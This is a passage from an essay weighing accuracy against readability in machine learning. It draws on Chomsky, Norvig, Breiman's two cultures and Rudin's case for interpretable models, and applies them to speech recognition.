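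In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, Church (2011) explains Chomsky's proof that no model with a finite number of states can handle unlimited nesting of patterns such as "either … or" and "if … then", because it would have to keep track of every unfinished clause. Real texts rarely contain more than two or three levels of nesting. Church adds that attempts to capture unusual long-distance patterns have tended to break more cases than they fixed. A rule can therefore be true of English and still make a recogniser worse, as some of MIT's pronunciation rules did.

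Chomsky's best-known example, "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", is grammatical but meaningless, while the same words in reverse order are ungrammatical. Neither sentence had ever occurred, so he argued that a statistical model could not distinguish them and that statistics therefore could not capture grammar. Norvig cites a model by Fernando Pereira, trained on newspaper text, that makes the first sentence 200,000 times as probable as the second. Chomsky was wrong that such a model could not distinguish them, but the grammatical rules behind the difference cannot be read from the ratio, so his objection that such models do not explain grammar still stands.

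Norvig also shows that a short, familiar and readable rule can be wrong. In a trillion words of English text, "I before E" gives the right order 79% of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers this to 75%, because words such as "science" and "ancient" make "cie" nearly three times as common as "cei". Some versions of the rule apply only where the letters sound like "ee", which would exclude both words. Because the rule is readable, Norvig could test it with a simple count, and anyone can suggest the missing condition.

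Another of his examples shows that a short formula can cover cases a table leaves out. Each judge on the US Supreme Court shakes hands with every other judge. The number of handshakes for n judges can be written as n × (n − 1) ÷ 2, or listed in a table running from no judges to nine. The two agree for up to nine judges, but only the formula gives the answer, 45, if Congress adds a tenth.

An accurate recogniser doesn't provide an explanation if "explanation" means a short statement of a principle, but it does better than most written rules if the word means predictions that survive testing. The handshake formula satisfies both definitions, and its advantage over the table is also a testable prediction. Trained networks can sometimes extend a pattern to new cases too, as wav2vec 2.0 did with "mad brother", though less consistently than a linguist's rule would.

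Norvig concedes that nobody can understand a model with billions of parameters by inspecting each one, but argues that people can learn from where it succeeds and fails. Studies of speech networks from 2025 and 2026 strengthen this reply, because researchers can now change a network's internal activity as well as observe its errors. Choi and colleagues, for example, found a direction in WavLM's activity that corresponds to voicing. Gauthier and colleagues' result supports Chomsky's side, since the pattern linking "dogs" and "runs" did not divide into the parts a linguist would use.

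### Breiman's case for accuracy

The statistician Leo Breiman thought that readable models had misled his profession. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) described two cultures among statisticians. Most assumed a form for the process that produced their data, estimated its parameters and drew conclusions from them. A minority treated the process as unknown and judged a model by its predictions on new data. He warned that the first group's conclusions describe the model's mechanism, and may be wrong about nature's if the model imitates nature poorly.

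Breiman listed speech recognition among the problems for which it was obviously unsuitable to assume that a given random process generated the data. Hidden Markov models, the standard method at the time, make that assumption. Engineers knew that speech did not fit it but kept the models for their low error rates, so the models belonged to both of the cultures Breiman described. The misleading averages in discriminatively trained recognisers support his warning.

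Breiman's main example uses records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. He compared how often two methods wrongly predicted whether a patient would survive. The first, logistic regression, gives each measurement a weight and adds up the results, which doctors can read. The second, a random forest, takes a vote among many decision trees, each built partly at random, and is very hard to read.

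| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Predict that everyone survives | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression, all 19 measurements | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression, its two top-ranked measurements | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression, measurement 12 only | 15.7% |
| Random forest, all 19 measurements | 12.3% |
| Random forest, measurement 12 only | 14.3% |

The regression's weights ranked measurements 7 and 11 as most important, but together they predict worse than assuming that everyone survives. The forest ranked 12 and 17 as most important. These are closely related, so either one alone carries most of the useful information.

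This shows that a readable model can mislead, but not that readable models must be less accurate. A regression on measurement 12 alone is easy to read, and it beat the regression that used all 19. The forest's remaining advantage of 3.4 percentage points amounts to about five patients. The unreadable model was most useful here for finding a good readable one. In a published reply, the statistician Brad Efron added that an earlier analysis had not overlooked these measurements, since 12 or 17 had appeared in 60% of its repeated runs.

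Breiman claims more broadly that more accurate models give more reliable information about nature. This is reasonable as a tendency, but accuracy gives no basis for choosing between models that predict equally well. Breiman recognised this problem and called it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. When he removed 2–3% of the training data at random, he could get a very different decision tree with almost the same error rate. A single tree, including one of IBM's, may therefore be one of many that contain different rules but predict about equally well.

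Another statistician, D. R. Cox, objected that people often need predictions for conditions quite unlike those in their data, and that such predictions become increasingly tentative without some understanding of the process. Breiman agreed. A new microphone or dialect creates the same difficulty in speech recognition, but engineers can often record examples and retrain. Breiman also proposed retraining on new data when a third commentator, Bruce Hoadley, warned that conditions change after a test. Cox's point matters most where nobody can collect the new data in time. Judea Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, likewise objected to Breiman's emphasis on prediction and distinguished models that describe data from models of what causes them.

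### Rudin's case for models that people can read

Hoadley worked for Fair, Isaac, a credit-scoring company whose models were both accurate and readable. Breiman called these models an exception and told a story about a money manager who chose shares using large neural networks. To explain the networks to clients, the firm showed them simple decision trees fitted to the networks' inputs and outputs, which the manager said kept them happy.

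The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin opposes this practice for high-stakes decisions such as parole and medical treatment. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that a second model built to explain the first must sometimes be wrong about it, because a completely faithful one could replace the original. An explanation that matches the original 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the person affected may not know which cases those are.

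Rudin's objection is sound for approximations. The assimilation rule that Pouw and colleagues tested, for example, would be a poor explanation of wav2vec 2.0. But some descriptions written after training are exact, such as the rules that Sproat and Riley made from decision trees. Interventions also avoid part of the objection because they test the original model rather than an imitation, though they can still leave most of the model unexplained.

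Rudin also disputes that a readable model must be less accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors and that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three learned rules had similar error rates to COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three.

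This is strong evidence against paying for COMPAS's secret score, but weaker evidence about complicated learned models, because experts designed COMPAS, and Rudin says its documentation suggests people could read it if the company published it. Her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid is more relevant. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these brought larger improvements.

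Rudin uses Breiman's Rashomon effect as a general reason to expect readable alternatives. If many different models are about equally accurate, at least one of them is probably simple. But a large set of accurate speech recognisers might still contain none that a person could read. Even when a readable one exists, Breiman's warning still applies to what it seems to show about the world. Rudin's claim is about knowing how the model reaches its decision, so the two positions are more compatible than they look.

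### Is there a readable recogniser that is accurate enough?

Most of Rudin's examples are tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. A recording is a long series of measurements, and no single measurement means "voiced" or "the start of a word". Rudin acknowledges that the choice of algorithm affects performance for images and speech, though not for most tables.

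Breiman's comparisons suggest that how much accuracy a readable model gives up depends on the task. On a set of diabetes records, a single decision tree had an error rate of 25.3% and a forest 24.2%, so someone who chose the readable tree would lose little accuracy. On a task of identifying 26 letters, the rates were 12.4% and 3.4%.

Rudin nevertheless thinks people can build partly readable networks for images. One such network identifies a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical clay-colored sparrow. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. Someone could try the same with speech by building a recogniser that, after identifying a "t", plays the stored recordings it matched. A listener could judge whether those recordings sounded like the new one, but might not be able to tell which features of the sound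 the network had compared.

No recogniser described in the preceding sections is both fully readable and as accurate as the best neural networks. Harpy's rules were readable, but it needed a restricted grammar and tuning to each speaker. Few people have recently tried to build a readable rival to neural networks, so the lack of one doesn't prove that it's impossible. Rudin proposes that organisations selling an unreadable model for certain high-stakes decisions should at least have to report how accurate readable methods are. For speech, that would show how much accuracy a buyer would lose by choosing a readable recogniser.

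The stakes also depend on whether someone can check the output. A person can check a doubtful transcript against the recording, whereas a judge cannot check in advance whether a defendant will be arrested again. But if nobody keeps the recording, or a program acts on the words immediately, the speaker may have no practical way to challenge a mistake.

### What experts can write down

It would be unfair to compare a trained recogniser with everything people know about speech, because written rules contain only what someone managed to put into words. Thompson (1989) wrote in *Speech recognition, AI and translation* that there was no complete theory of how context and the speaker affect the sound of a phoneme, and that recognisers implemented even the incomplete theories imperfectly.

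People can use much more than that because, as Kurzweil observed, they often follow rules without being aware of them. An American can pronounce the t in "water" as a tap without having heard the phonetic term.

Skill doesn't depend on being able to state rules, but a fault may still be easier to find when there is a rule to read. Unstated knowledge can also help correct a recogniser. For example, a native speaker who marks "greem boat" as a mistake provides a useful test without having to explain the phonology.

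### Correction with and without reading

Some corrections, such as adding a missing pronunciation to a dictionary, require reading part of the system, while others need only testing and retraining. Researchers did not have to read the commercial recognisers to discover their higher error rates for Black speakers, or to propose training them on more varied speech. The comparison of identical phrases was still useful, because without it a company might have spent its effort on the language model.

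Reading the training data can be as useful as reading the model. An engineer who doesn't understand the network could still search the data for silence or music paired with unrelated text, a suspected cause of Whisper's invented sentences.

Even readable rules need testing, as Moran found with "guvmer", but reading them can show where a change is unlikely to matter. If a written rule applied only to English, an engineer would have good reason to expect that changing it wouldn't affect Chinese. The engineers who suppressed Whisper's invented text had to measure the damage to its Chinese, and speakers of an untested language could be the first to find such damage.
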